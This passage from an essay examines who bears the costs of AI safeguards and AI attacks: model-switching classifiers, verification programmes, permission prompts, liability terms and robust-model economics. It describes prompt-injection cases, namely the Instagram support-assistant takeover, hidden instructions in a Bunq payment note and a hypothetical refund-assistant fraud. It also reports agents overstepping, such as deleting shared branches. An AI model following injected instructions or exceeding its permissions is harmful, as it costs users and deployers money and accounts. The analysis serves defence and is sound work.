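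| 1 September | Fable 5.1 | About 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per Claude Code session |
| 9 November | Fable 5.2 | About 55% fewer blocks than Fable 5.1 |

For the August change, Anthropic rewrote the plain-English rules behind the biology classifier, asked experts to comment, and retrained the classifier on new examples. Its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) lists interpreting lab results and asking about symptoms among the things that should now work. Virology, toxicology and molecular design still trigger a switch, because helpful and harmful work in those fields can look the same. For example, scientists developed the blood-pressure drug captopril by isolating the parts of a snake venom that make blood pressure crash.

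The company says that finishing this work before launch would have delayed the model for everyone by weeks or months. That is a fair reason, but people with medical questions put up with an unfinished filter for two months so that programmers and lawyers could have the model sooner.

Part of September's improvement came from a change in the rules. Anthropic lets Fable 5.1 search for software vulnerabilities, which it did not let Fable 5 do, but still bars it from writing exploits, the code that takes advantage of them. The 60% fall therefore includes requests that Anthropic used to block on purpose and now permits.

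Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* also allows a rough estimate of how much the remaining safeguards reduce performance. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of programming agents, Fable 5.1 scored 55.8% and Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9%, though both use the same underlying model. In *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, the blogger paddo (2026) attributes the 5.1-point gap to the safeguards, even though the tasks have nothing to do with cybersecurity. If so, the safeguards removed more than half of Mythos 5.1's lead over Opus 5, the next model down, which scored 52.3%. Some of the gap may be chance, since Anthropic puts the standard error on a related science test at 3.5 to 4.5 points per model.

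With Fable 5.2, cybersecurity blocks fell by about 60% and biology blocks by about 40%, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). An overall fall of 55% implies that about three quarters of the blocks under Fable 5.1 concerned cybersecurity. Multiplying the shares left after each successive fall suggests that biology switches are at roughly a tenth of their June level (0.15 × 0.6 = 0.09) and cybersecurity switches at about a sixth of their July level (0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16). These are loose estimates, since Anthropic measured the falls on different products. It has not given a new figure for the share of sessions affected.

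Fable 5.2 still blocks penetration testing (attacking a system with its owner's permission to find weaknesses), exploit writing and most biology research. Opus 4.8 answers the blocked cybersecurity requests, and Opus 5 answers the biology ones. The safeguards still catch some harmless work. TecnoAndroid's *Claude Mythos 5.2 scova più bug* reports that under Fable 5.1, a request to log in to a cloud server could trigger a switch to another model even when Fable itself had set up the account. Le Goff's *Claude Fable 5.2 réduit les faux positifs de 55 %* mentions an outside evaluation in which Fable 5.2 switched models when asked for a plan to make an application more secure.

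A switch can happen even if the user never raises the subject. In Opus 5, which has a narrower version of the same safeguards, files, search results and connected tools can also set one off, according to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*.

### Who gains from a blocked request

Fable's filters reverse the usual externality, because users bear the burden and outsiders benefit. A system administrator gets a weaker answer about her own server, which may keep a hospital patient she will never meet from having their records stolen. Nobody asked her whether she wanted to contribute.

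If she could choose, she would probably turn the filter off, just as Varian's home user would pay hardly anything to protect Amazon. This is a good argument for letting the provider impose the filter, but the provider may not choose the right width. Anthropic loses when annoyed customers leave and gains when it avoids a scandal or another government order, but those losses and gains need not match the $B$ and $H$ of the people concerned.

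Zvi Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi, made the strongest case for Anthropic in June. He argued that the company was never going to offer the public an unfiltered Mythos, so users would otherwise have had Opus all of the time instead of 5% of the time. On this view, even a biologist whose every question went to Opus 4.8 had lost nothing, since she had Opus 4.8 before. The argument works for the launch but less well for the July classifier, which made the filter stricter for programmers who already had the model. It also assumes that the company could not have built a better filter sooner.

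Critics reply that the users who lose most are often the ones protecting everybody else. Scientific American's *The U.S. restricted Anthropic’s powerful Fable model* reports that Mozilla used an earlier Mythos model to find 271 vulnerabilities, which it fixed in one version of Firefox. Dozens of security experts and executives signed an open letter arguing that loss of access would slow the people who fix flaws before hackers use them. Alan Woodward, a professor of cybersecurity at the University of Surrey, feared that customers would turn to Chinese models. The signatories and Woodward were objecting to the government's order, which removed the model entirely. A switch to Opus 4.8 does much less harm, but it still affects defenders more than attackers, because a criminal can look for another model while a bank's security team will probably follow its employer's rules.

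Even Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher who had just joined Anthropic, called the launch safeguards "a little too trigger-happy". The company later let Fable look for vulnerabilities, which partly meets the critics' objections. Defenders who need to show that a vulnerability is exploitable, often by writing an exploit, still have to apply for special access.

### Proving who you are

A filter that checks only the request has to treat a security team and an attacker the same way. If the provider knows that the request comes from a security team, the probability of misuse, $p$, falls, and the provider can safely allow the same request. Verified-access programmes work this way.

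Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* has had three tiers since October 2026. Defense Access covers work such as analysing malware and confirming that a vulnerability is real. Individuals can apply for it, including volunteers who maintain open-source software. Red Team Access adds penetration testing and exploit writing, and is open only to organisations, with up to 75 people in each. Specialized Access covers testing systems such as power grids and allows up to 25 people. Anthropic reviews those applications together with the US government. None of the tiers is open to people on the free plan.

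An Anthropic help page for an earlier version of the programme described it as free, but applicants must meet security and eligibility requirements. For Defense Access, an organisation must use multi-factor login and replace its access keys at least every seven days, with stricter rules from 15 December. Red Team Access also requires background checks and company-controlled devices. A small testing firm with none of the recognised credentials must have been in business for at least a year and have two certified testers. Enrolled customers must normally let Anthropic retain their data, and a firm needs separate approval to use the access for its clients.

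Suppose the application takes three hours and each wrong switch wastes ten minutes. Applying then saves time only after 18 wrong switches. A security firm might reach that number in a week, but a volunteer who maintains one small library might take a year and would reasonably not apply. The programme therefore helps frequent users most and leaves occasional users subject to the filter. Approved users may still find some permitted work blocked, and Anthropic can withdraw their access at its discretion.

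Biologists had to wait longer. In September, the equivalent Life Sciences Verification Program was open only to selected American organisations, by invitation, R&D World reported. By November, Anthropic was inviting organisations in biomedical research to apply, according to *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

OpenAI launched a similar scheme, Trusted Access for Cyber, in February 2026. Individuals could verify their identity, companies could request access for a whole team, and researchers who needed more permissive models could ask to join an invitation-only group.

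The identity check is quick for people with the right documents. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* requires a physical passport, driving licence or national identity card, and sometimes a live selfie. Photocopies, student cards and digital licences are not accepted, so someone whose only current identification is on a phone cannot pass. An outside company, Persona, holds the images, and Anthropic can view them when reviewing an appeal. Users therefore have to trust another company with documents that identity thieves would want. In *Anthropic's Claude Rolls Out End-User Identity Verification*, Forrester analysts expect such checks to improve security but warn that they may reduce usability and access and drive some users away.

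### Approving an agent's actions

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, edits files and runs commands on a programmer's computer. Until August 2026 it asked for permission by default before most of these actions, so that a user who read a harmful command could stop it before it ran. In one of the company's own incidents, for example, someone asked an agent to "clean up old branches" and it set about deleting copies of the code that other people shared.

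Claude Code users approve nearly all permission prompts. Anthropic put the rate at 93% in *How we built Claude Code auto mode* and at 97% in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most commands are harmless, so a high approval rate does not prove carelessness. But the same users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents before starting work, which suggests that they read plans more closely than commands. A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips permission prompts altogether.

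Reading every approval prompt carefully can cost more than the mistakes it prevents, so users who skim them are not simply lazy. Suppose a programmer sees 100 prompts a day, needs 30 seconds to read each one properly, and costs her employer $60 an hour. Careful reading then costs $50 a day. If one command in 10,000 is dangerous, the employer spends $5,000 on reading for each dangerous command, and many mistakes cost less than that to repair.

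To test how well people review commands, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. The testers worked in a test environment and knew they were in a coding study, but not which behaviour it measured. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Nothing dangerous ran. Anthropic then gave the same commands to its automated check, which it calls auto mode.

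| | Automated check blocked it | Automated check allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester stopped it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

The testers stopped 143 of the dangerous commands (13.6%), and the check stopped 937 (89%). Combining the two would have stopped only six more than the check alone. The testers stopped about 17% early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the check's rate did not change with the length of the session.

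Anthropic sells Claude Code, ran the study, and published it to justify making auto mode the default. The testers were working on code that was not theirs, so they had less to lose than programmers at their own companies. If the fastest clickers reached 50 prompts soonest, part of the decline may reflect who they were rather than fatigue. The study planted only dangerous commands, so it does not measure how often the check stops harmless ones. Still, real programmers would have to be several times more alert than the testers to match the check, and their 97% approval rate gives little reason to think they are.

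The check works in two stages, like the newer jailbreak filters. It reads the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions but not the agent's explanations, so the agent cannot persuade it to allow an action. In an earlier test on 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic's staff, it wrongly blocked 0.4%. It missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped. In most of the misses the company examined, the check detected the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as permission.

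Researchers at HKUST and ETH Zurich found that auto mode's check let through most unsafe actions in tasks designed to leave the user's permission unclear, according to besthub.dev's summary, *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*

Anthropic also changed who pays for the check, which uses some extra tokens each time it examines an action. Customers paid for these tokens until 7 August, when Anthropic stopped charging Claude Code users on the Pro, Max, Ultra and Team plans for them. The company planned to do the same within about a month for Enterprise customers and those who buy access through its API or a cloud provider.

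The old charge was small, but it discouraged users from choosing the option that caught the most dangerous commands. Clicking "approve" without reading and switching the prompts off were both free. Anthropic now absorbs the cost or spreads it over all its customers. It may also gain from the change, since it reports that Team and Enterprise customers who use auto mode complete about 25% more code changes, and more work usually means more paid use. But those customers chose auto mode, so they may have been busier anyway.

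### Who is responsible after the click

Suppose a programmer at the kitchen-equipment retailer asks Claude Code to delete old test orders. Claude Code shows her a permission prompt for a command that would also delete the real orders. She approves it, as she has approved sixty other commands since lunch.

She did click, so it would be odd to say that she has no responsibility at all. But the click shows only that she allowed the command, not that she understood it. Treating it as proof of understanding would be similar to the British banks' mistake of treating a withdrawal near the customer's home as a sign of carelessness. Anthropic's own results make the click even weaker evidence, because 86% of testers approved a clearly dangerous command. The company therefore cannot reasonably describe the prompt as a dependable human check.

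A user's approval of a plan should count for more because users often reject plans. A deliberate decision to switch the prompts off should also count for more, if the person knew what the setting did.

With auto mode, the programmer might never see the command. She would have given only the original instruction, and the check's most common known error is treating an instruction as permission for more than it allows. It seems fair for the provider to take on more of the responsibility, since it designed the check and can improve it, although the terms of service may assign the loss to someone else. Anthropic says that auto mode does not eliminate risk and still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

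That advice leaves users with the decisions that can do the most damage. Even the testers who had seen few prompts approved more than four in five of the dangerous commands. Someone who reviews one important change a week may do much better, but the study did not test that. The retailer can protect its order database more reliably by giving the agent a copy and withholding the password to the original, so that a careless approval would destroy only the copy.

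## What attacks cost and how contracts pass on the losses

In June 2026 Meta disclosed that thieves had taken more than 20,000 Instagram accounts through its AI support assistant (Fadilpašić, *Meta reveals over 20,000 Instagram accounts hacked and stolen*, 2026). These thieves attacked the AI system itself, whereas most AI-related crime uses AI as a tool, for example to fake a voice or write a scam email. Reporters documented the attack and whom it hurt.

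Meta had introduced the assistant to help people who had lost access to their accounts. A thief used a VPN to appear to be in the account owner's region, started a password reset and asked the assistant to link a new email address to the account. The assistant sent a confirmation code to the new address, followed by a link for choosing a new password. According to The Decoder's *Hackers hijacked high-profile Instagram accounts by simply asking Meta's AI chatbot*, some thieves also had to pass an automated identity check, which they did with a fake selfie video made from the victim's public photos. IBTimes UK's *The Chatbot Asked No Questions* (2026) notes that researchers disagreed about whether two-factor login would have stopped the attack.

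The account owners lost the most. Short usernames can sell for six figures, and two of the stolen ones were reportedly worth more than $1 million together. Some owners told reporters that they could not reach a human at Meta. The company's manual review takes days, and by then a thief may have sold the account. The victims included the cosmetics chain Sephora and the senior enlisted leader of the US Space Force. Thieves also took the dormant Obama White House account and posted a claim that Shiites controlled the White House. None of the owners had chosen the assistant, and many had probably never used it.

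People on Telegram had been discussing the flaw since March, according to Engadget's *Meta's AI support chatbot made it ridiculously easy for hackers* (2026), but Meta did not disable the feature until 29 May. A confirmation message to the old email address would have stopped most of the thefts, but it would also have blocked some honest users, because people who have lost access to their old email are among those who most need help with recovery. Meta left the check out, and users who had no part in that decision lost their accounts.

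### Why nobody has a reliable count

Surveys are a poor guide to how often this happens. Britain's main official survey, the *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026) from DSIT, the government's technology department, asked 2,112 businesses and 1,085 charities in late 2025 about breaches in the previous twelve months. Its list of breach types includes phishing, malware and account takeovers but not attacks on AI systems. If Sephora had taken part after a theft like this one, it would have reported a takeover of a social media account, and its answer would not have shown that an AI assistant gave the account away.

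The survey also covers only the breaches that an organisation noticed and was willing to mention. Only 40% of businesses that noticed a breach reported their most disruptive one to anyone outside the business. A successful prompt injection is especially easy to miss, because the retailer's records may show only a polite email and a refund.

IBM, which sells security products, sponsored the best-known survey that covers AI systems (IBM, 2026). More than 20% of the 602 organisations surveyed reported a breach that targeted their AI models or applications. All 602 had suffered a breach of some kind, so this percentage cannot be applied to organisations in general.

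In IBM's 2025 study, 13% of respondents reported such a breach and 8% did not know whether they had suffered one, according to Digital Watch's *AI breaches push data leak costs to new heights despite global decline*. If most of that 8% had suffered one, better detection could explain most of the rise to just over 20%.

Many of these breaches probably did not involve fooling a model. The two most common causes, at 27% each, were weaknesses in connected software, such as plug-ins, and badly configured cloud services. No other cause can have exceeded 27%, so if IBM counted prompt injection separately, it caused an AI breach at no more than about 6% of the organisations in the study.

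The cost figures are no firmer. IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2026* puts the average cost of a model inversion attack, in which someone reconstructs private training data from a model's answers, at $6 million, compared with $4.99 million for all breaches. But IBM's press release gives the same $6 million as the average for breaches in which the attackers used AI, mostly for impersonation and malware. Both may be true, but the figure is weak evidence of what an attack on an AI system costs.

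The British survey found far smaller losses. The median business put the cost of its most disruptive breach at £0, and 95% put it at £4,000 or less. DSIT includes failed attacks, most of them phishing emails, whereas IBM studies organisations whose data attackers reached. The British figures are probably the better guide to what a typical attack costs a small retailer, and IBM's to what a severe one costs.

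Other estimates are much higher. IT Brief UK quotes research for AvePoint, which sells data-protection software, in which almost nine in ten organisations reported an "AI-related breach" within a year. That label is so broad that it could include an employee pasting a confidential file into a chatbot. Official databases can have the same problem. The OECD incident-monitor entry *AI-Driven Cyberattacks and Data Breaches Highlight Security Gaps* (2026) lists a survey by the security company Bitdefender as an incident. The survey combines scams that used AI with leaks through language models.

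Much of the remaining public record consists of demonstrations. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) describes how four research teams each broke AI agents in a different way within ten days in July. Such demonstrations prove that an attack is possible, but a retailer cannot use them to estimate the chance of an attack next year.

### How a loss spreads

A deployer's customers are usually the first people outside the company to suffer. Vissers and Van hamme (2026), in *How we helped Bunq secure their financial AI assistant*, describe a flaw they found while testing the assistant of Bunq, a digital bank with more than 20 million customers. The tester sent a customer €0.02 and hid instructions in the payment's description. When the customer asked the assistant for her recent transactions, it read the instructions, which could make it show her a personalised phishing message in the bank's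 app.

Their company, Blue41, sells protection against such attacks, so it has an interest in publicising the case. The attack is simple enough to be believable, though, since anyone who can send a customer two cents can get text into the bank's model. A customer who then handed over her login would have lost money without being obviously careless, because people have good reason to trust messages in their bank's app.

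An attacker who finds wording that fools one shop's assistant can also try it on every other shop whose assistant uses the same model. Suppose it works on 1,000 shops and costs each of them $2,000. The total loss is $2 million, but no single shop has reason to spend $10,000 investigating a $2,000 loss. The model's provider might see the pattern across all the shops, but it bears none of the loss.

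These firms can incur losses even when no attack has happened. When the US government withdrew Fable 5 over the Amazon researchers' report, every business that had built on the model lost access to it.

Besides these shared risks, many failures start with the deployer. Joos reported in *IBM finds 92% of companies hit by AI security breaches lacked basic access controls* (2026) that 92% of the firms in IBM's study that had an AI incident had inadequate access controls, and that it made almost no difference whether they used an open or a proprietary model. The 92% would be more informative alongside the same figure for firms that had no AI incident. If, for example, 85% of those firms also had inadequate controls, the lack of controls would explain little about why incidents happened.

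Attacks can harm public bodies without costing them money. The false post on the Obama White House account caused no measurable financial loss, but it appeared under a name that people associate with the American government. The thieves only had to take over an account on a platform whose support system the government did not run.

### What small organisations can spend

DSIT's results by size show that small businesses do less to protect themselves than large ones. A micro business has fewer than ten staff, and a large one has 250 or more.

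| Share of UK businesses that | Micro | Small | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| noticed a breach or attack in the past year | 42% | 46% | 65% | 69% |
| gave staff security training | 14% | 33% | 54% | 84% |
| had a formal security policy | 31% | 52% | 75% | 89% |
| reviewed the risks from immediate suppliers | 12% | 22% | 30% | 48% |

Small firms report fewer breaches, perhaps because they attract fewer attackers. DSIT suggests that they may also be worse at noticing them.

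The last row matters most for AI because a small retailer rarely trains a model, so most of its risk comes from what it buys. About 31% of British businesses were using AI, adopting it or considering it. Of these, only 24% had any AI security practices, and 31% had no plans to introduce any.

In CSIS's *Who Pays?*, Emma Surnow argues that the heaviest losses from AI-powered cyberattacks may fall on small and foreign firms. Small firms often can't afford good security, and the developers of the best defensive models have mostly given access to large companies. Surnow is writing about attacks that use AI as a tool, but small firms face the same shortage of money when they have to defend their own AI assistants.

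Small firms lose less in cash terms. One in twenty micro and small businesses put the cost of its worst breach above £4,000, while the same share of medium and large businesses put it above £10,000. But £4,000 could be a month's profit for a café. DSIT did not compare losses with turnover, so we cannot tell from its survey whether small firms lose more in proportion to their size.

### What users agree to

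Contracts determine how much of a loss a victim can recover from others. Newman and Sawicki (2026), in *The Terms and Conditions of Generative AI*, studied the online terms of 86 products, from ChatGPT and Claude to small image and writing tools. They started with a list of the most-visited AI websites and a list from a law firm, and collected the terms between January and May 2025. At least two research assistants read each set.

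Suppose a freelance designer stores client files with an AI assistant, and an attacker tricks the assistant into sending them out. The table shows how common contract terms would affect her.

| Term | Share of the 86 products | Effect on the designer |
|---|---|---|
| Excludes or limits warranties | 97.7% | The provider has not promised that the product is secure |
| Rules out whole categories of damages | 96.5% | She probably cannot claim for the client who left over the leak |
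| Requires the user to compensate the provider | 87.2% | If a client sues the provider, she may have to pay its costs |
| Voids negligence claims | 84.9% | She cannot sue the provider for carelessly leaving a known hole open |
| Caps damages | 83.7% | She can recover only a small sum, however large her loss |
| Requires arbitration | 54.7% | A private arbitrator hears most disputes instead of a judge |
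| Bars class actions | 51.2% | She cannot join other victims in one lawsuit |

Of the 72 products that cap damages, 24 limit them to what the user has paid, seven set a fixed sum between $50 and $500, and 41 combine the two. Adobe Firefly, for instance, limits damages to $100 or the last three months' fees, whichever is greater. If the designer pays $20 a month and loses a $5,000 client, her three months' fees come to $60, so she could recover at most $100. Under a cap based only on fees, someone using a free version would get nothing. Newman and Sawicki suggest that many companies add a fixed sum because American courts might refuse to enforce a cap of $0.

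In some respects, the terms of AI products are better for users than those in other online industries. An earlier study of 100 firms in other sectors found arbitration clauses in 66% of online terms and class-action waivers in 65%. Of the 47 AI products with an arbitration clause, 36 let users take certain disputes to court, and 31 of those 36 allow small-claims cases. Only one in nine products shortens the time a user has to bring a claim. Among the products that allocate the costs of arbitration, only one expressly makes the user pay them.

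This makes it easier to bring a claim, but few people would spend a day in small-claims court for $100. Class actions deal with this by combining small claims. If 20,000 victims could each recover $100, a lawyer could bring one case worth $2 million. If each victim had to sue alone, most would give up. The cap and the ban on class actions therefore do more harm together than either would alone, and 44 of the 86 products have the ban.

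The user's duty to compensate the provider, called an indemnity, looks like the most alarming of these terms. It appears in 75 of the 86 sets of terms, and in 80% of those, just using the service can trigger it. Only two providers make a similar promise to the user, and both promises concern copyright.

Newman and Sawicki argue that a provider might sue its own customers, despite the objection that this would be foolish. They point out that the record industry sued ordinary people for sharing music, and that a bankrupt provider's trustee might have a duty to collect whatever users owed. Their examples are about copyright, where the law allows damages of up to $150,000 per work. A claim over a security breach seems unlikely against someone like the designer, but is easier to imagine against a small business that signed up on the same public terms.

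A clause in the terms may not be enforceable. American courts usually enforce exclusions of warranties and often enforce waivers of negligence claims, but Newman and Sawicki consider the enforceability of the broadest AI waivers unclear, and some laws override such terms. Few users can tell which terms are unenforceable, so even those terms can discourage people from complaining. The study also gives every product equal weight, so an obscure photo editor counts as much as ChatGPT.

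Terms may have changed since early 2025, as 96.5% of the products allow changes without the user's agreement. But *Loyal Agent Evals* (Greenwood, 2026) found that the consumer terms of Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok still left most of the risk with users in April 2026. Higher-priced tiers generally gave users more access without changing their legal position.

### What businesses agree to

Newman and Sawicki excluded the big cloud platforms and business products sold under private contracts, so their percentages do not describe the contracts that large deployers sign. Evidence on those contracts comes mainly from lawyers' experience. *Agentic AI* (2026), a briefing from the international law firm Clifford Chance, describes the terms customers usually get when they buy AI agents without heavy negotiation.

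The supplier provides the software "as is", without promising how well it will work. Many contracts add that the customer should not rely on the model's output. For an agent, this also covers its actions, so if it pays the wrong company, the customer bears the loss even if they set the agent up correctly. Contracts commonly exclude lost profits, lost data and indirect losses, and limit liability for other losses to the fees the customer has paid.

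An agent is likely to cause the losses that these contracts exclude. A chatbot's owner may have to apologize for a bad answer, but an agent can delete a database or sell a $900 oven for $9. Suppliers sometimes promise to cover claims that their software infringes a copyright or patent, but they rarely promise to cover claims from people the agent has harmed in other ways.

Many customers also have no right to see the logs they would need to work out why an agent acted as it did, which makes it harder both to fix the problem and to prove who was at fault. A retailer that wants to blame the model has to show that its own settings were not at fault, and the best evidence may be on the supplier's computers. The retailer's position is therefore closer to that of the British bank customers than the American ones.

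Clifford Chance earns part of its income by negotiating better terms for customers, so it has some reason to stress how bad the standard terms are, and it gives no figures for how common they are. Greenwood's reading of actual contracts does support the general picture. For example, OpenAI's business agreement states that OpenAI is not the customer's legal agent, a role that would have brought duties of loyalty and care. xAI's enterprise terms also disclaim that role.

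Suppliers have a reasonable case for these limits. A supplier that charges a shop $1,000 a month cannot know whether the shop will let the model only answer questions about opening hours or also make payments from its bank account. If the supplier had to cover any loss, it would charge careful customers for the risks that reckless ones take, or refuse to sell agents at all. Customers choose what their agents may do, so leaving the loss with them encourages them to choose carefully.

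The weakness in this argument is moral hazard. A provider whose liability is capped at its fees has little to lose if it does a poor job of training the model to resist hostile text.

Suppliers also accept more responsibility when customers insist on it. Greenwood points to companies that sell software to law firms. Lawyers who share clients' secrets with an ordinary outsider could lose the legal protection for those secrets, so these suppliers often agree by contract to act as the firm's confidential agent, with limited duties. The usual terms for AI therefore depend partly on the market and could change. But a kitchen-equipment retailer may never ask for such a promise because, unlike a law firm, it can use the software without one.

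### One theft, traced through the contracts

Suppose an attacker emails the retailer's refund assistant over a weekend, claiming each time that the head of customer service has approved a refund. The assistant pays 100 refunds averaging $180 to cards the attacker controls. It also sends the attacker the order records of 2,000 people, including the customer's sister, who once received a mixer as a present. The amounts below are invented, with an hour of each person's time valued at $20.

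| Loss | Amount | Who bears it |
|---|---|---|
| Refunds paid to the thief | $18,000 | Retailer |
| Investigation and letters to the people affected | $25,000 | Retailer |
| Profit on sales lost afterwards | $30,000 | Retailer |
| An hour spent by each of 2,000 people on changing details and watching for fraud | $40,000 | The people whose records leaked |

The retailer's share is $73,000. It can recover some of this from the provider only if it first shows that the provider broke a promise, and software supplied "as is" comes with very few promises. Even then, the exclusions rule out the $30,000 of lost profit, and the provider will argue that the investigation was an indirect loss too. The refunds have the best chance of counting as a direct loss.

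The retailer pays $1,050 a month in model fees for its assistant, or $12,600 a year. If the contract then caps damages at a year's fees, the retailer can recover at most $12,600, about 17% of its losses. A lawyer might cost more than that, so the retailer will probably not sue. The provider will probably face only a complaint and perhaps lose a customer.

If the retailer had bought a ready-made assistant from a software company that rents the model, it could claim from the software company up to the cap in their contract, and the software company could claim from the provider up to the cap in a second contract. The software company may be a small firm without $73,000 to spare, so the retailer's recovery may be limited by what the firm can pay rather than by the cap.

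The retailer also has its own terms with its customers. Greenwood notes that a company building on a model can promise its customers more than the provider promised it. The provider's terms leave the retailer free to compensate its customers for any loss its assistant causes, or to apply the provider's caps to them.

The retailer's choice matters most to customers whose orders the thief used. One of them may try to return a broken mixer in May and learn that the retailer's records show a refund in March. If the retailer treats that record as proof that she was refunded, she loses $180, and customers like her bear part of the $18,000 loss that the table assigns to the retailer.

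The sister has signed nothing, so neither cap binds her. She might sue the retailer, which chose to let an assistant send out order records, or the provider, whose model followed the thief's instructions. Liability law would determine whether she won. But if the retailer had accepted an indemnity of the kind that most of the public terms contain, the provider could ask the retailer to repay whatever she won from the provider. The retailer would then be paying for the provider's part of the failure as well as its own.

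The retailer pays only $12,600 a year, so it has little hope of negotiating a better contract. Clifford Chance expects customers who pay substantial sums to win better terms, and advises others to limit what the agent can do. If the retailer had allowed refunds only to the card that paid for the order, it would have saved the $18,000 without anyone's consent. Protecting the 2,000 addresses would have required a second limit, on what the assistant can put in an email.

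## When a defence pays for the organisation that buys it

Limiting refunds to the card used for the purchase is an easy choice for the retailer because it costs little. Defences that make a system worse at its ordinary job are harder to judge, because the retailer accepts worse performance on every input and benefits only on the few from attackers.

Suppose the retailer also uses a classifier to decide refunds from customers' photographs of broken goods. It handles 100,000 photographs a year. An ordinary mistake costs $5 of staff time to correct. A thief who alters a photograph of an undamaged pan so that the classifier detects a crack gets a $50 refund.

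### How much accuracy to give up

Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2025), in *You Don’t Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, compare the expected cost of errors from an ordinary model and a robust one. Let $A$ be the ordinary model's accuracy, $p$ the attack rate, and $z$ the accuracy that the robust model gives up. Let $c$ be the cost of an attacked error divided by the cost of an ordinary one, which is 10 for the photographs. They assume that every attack on the ordinary model succeeds and that the robust model judges attacked inputs as well as any others. In units of one ordinary error, the costs per input are

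$$\text{ordinary: } (1-p)(1-A)+pc \qquad\quad \text{robust: } (1-p)(1-A+z)+pc(1-A+z)$$

Setting the two equal gives the largest loss of accuracy worth accepting:

$$z=\frac{pcA}{(1-p)+pc}$$

The numerator is what the robust model would save if it lost no accuracy, and the denominator is the cost of each unit of lost accuracy. The paper's simplified equations contain misprints, but this result agrees with its worked example. If the ordinary model is 95% accurate, 1% of inputs are attacks and all errors cost the same, the robust model can lose up to 0.95 percentage points of accuracy, so it must be at least 94.05% accurate. Other values give very different answers.

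| Attack rate | Attacked error costs the same | Costs 10 times as much | Costs 100 times as much |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.1 points | 0.9 points | 8.6 points |
| 1% | 0.95 points | 8.7 points | 47.7 points |
| 5% | 4.8 points | 32.8 points | 79.8 points |

With the photographs, the retailer could accept a loss of up to 8.7 points of accuracy. Its ordinary mistakes now cost $24,750 a year and the thefts cost $50,000, a total of $74,750. A robust model that is 87% accurate, eight points worse than the current one, would reduce the total to $70,850, saving the retailer $3,900 a year.

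That leaves out the extra cost of training. Let $d$ be that cost per prediction, again in units of one ordinary error. The largest acceptable loss becomes

$$z=\frac{pcA-d}{(1-p)+pc}$$

If robust training adds $20,000 a year, it adds 20 cents per photograph, or 4% of the cost of a $5 error, and the limit falls from 8.7 points to 5.0. For a company with a million photographs a year, the same $20,000 adds only 2 cents per photograph, and the limit would be 8.3 points. Raff and colleagues say that robust training can easily take 100 to 1,000 times as much computing as ordinary training. Bartoldson and colleagues gave a far lower figure of nine times for a step of the usual method, so a buyer should get a quotation before using either figure.

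### Defences that work only some of the time

No robust model judges attacked inputs as well as ordinary ones. The network that Mądry and colleagues trained was right on 87.3% of clean pictures but only 45.8% of attacked ones. Samsinger and colleagues allow for this with a measure they call the correct-classification rate:

$$\text{CCR}(p)=(1-p)\times\text{accuracy on clean inputs}+p\times\text{accuracy on attacked inputs}$$

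At an attack rate of 1%, Mądry's robust network gets 86.9% of all pictures right. The ordinary network gets 94.2% right, even if it fails on every attacked picture. The robust one comes out ahead only when

$$p>\frac{\Delta\text{acc}}{\Delta\text{acc}+\Delta\text{rob}}$$

where $\Delta\text{acc}$ is the accuracy it loses on clean inputs and $\Delta\text{rob}$ is the accuracy it gains on attacked ones. With a loss of 7.9 points and a gain of 45.8, the threshold is 14.7%. Samsinger and colleagues put it at about 17%, perhaps because they credited the ordinary network with some correct answers under attack. Few systems receive that many hostile inputs.

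With a faster form of adversarial training, which reuses each batch of training pictures several times, the undefended network still did best when the attack rate was below about 10%. Between 10% and 30%, a lightly defended version did best, and above 30%, a more heavily defended one did. A buyer who expects a moderate attack rate should therefore want a moderately robust model, although a research paper would probably emphasise the most robust one.

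These thresholds treat all errors as equally costly. For the retailer, a theft costs ten times as much as any other error, but the 87% model still costs more than the ordinary one once its failures under attack are counted. Thieves would succeed with 542 of their 1,000 altered photographs, and the yearly total would be $91,450, against $74,750 for the ordinary model. Each theft would have to cost more than about $86 before the 87% model saved money. The rule from Raff and colleagues gave a small saving for the same model only because it was based on a much better defence than any available in 2017.

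Robust models have since improved. The best CIFAR-10 model in Bunzel's survey correctly classifies 93.6% of clean pictures and 75.28% of attacked ones. Assuming an ordinary network of that size scored 97% on clean pictures, the threshold would be about 4%. At a 1% attack rate, the robust model would then reduce the total cost of errors whenever an attacked error cost more than about 4.5 times as much as an ordinary one. The retailer would save about $20,800 a year, less the cost of running a very large network. The 17% figure is therefore out of date as a rule of thumb, although the method behind it is sound.

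### Attackers who also count costs

So far the attack rate has been a fixed number, but thieves decide whether to attack. Samsinger and colleagues treat the matter as a game in which the defender picks a model and the attacker picks whether to attack, each trying to do as well as possible. Let $G$ be what a successful attempt earns, $F$ what a failed one costs the attacker, and $k$ the cost of making the attempt. Attacking pays if the success rate is above

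$$\frac{k+F}{G+F}$$

They expect this threshold to be close to zero in practice, since computing is cheap and the law seldom punishes such attacks. Attackers will then attack every input they can reach. The defender's choice depends mainly on the share of inputs within reach, which they suggest may be as low as 1%.

The retailer may be able to raise the threshold. If an attempt costs a thief $2, a success earns $50 and a failure costs a blocked account worth $10, he needs to succeed more than 20% of the time. Against the 87% model he succeeds 54% of the time, so he carries on. If a blocked account cost him $60 to replace, he would need 56%, and he would give up. The retailer's yearly bill would then look like this:

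| Model | What thieves do | Yearly cost of errors |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | attack | $74,750 |
| Robust | attack | $91,450 |
| Robust | give up | $64,350 |

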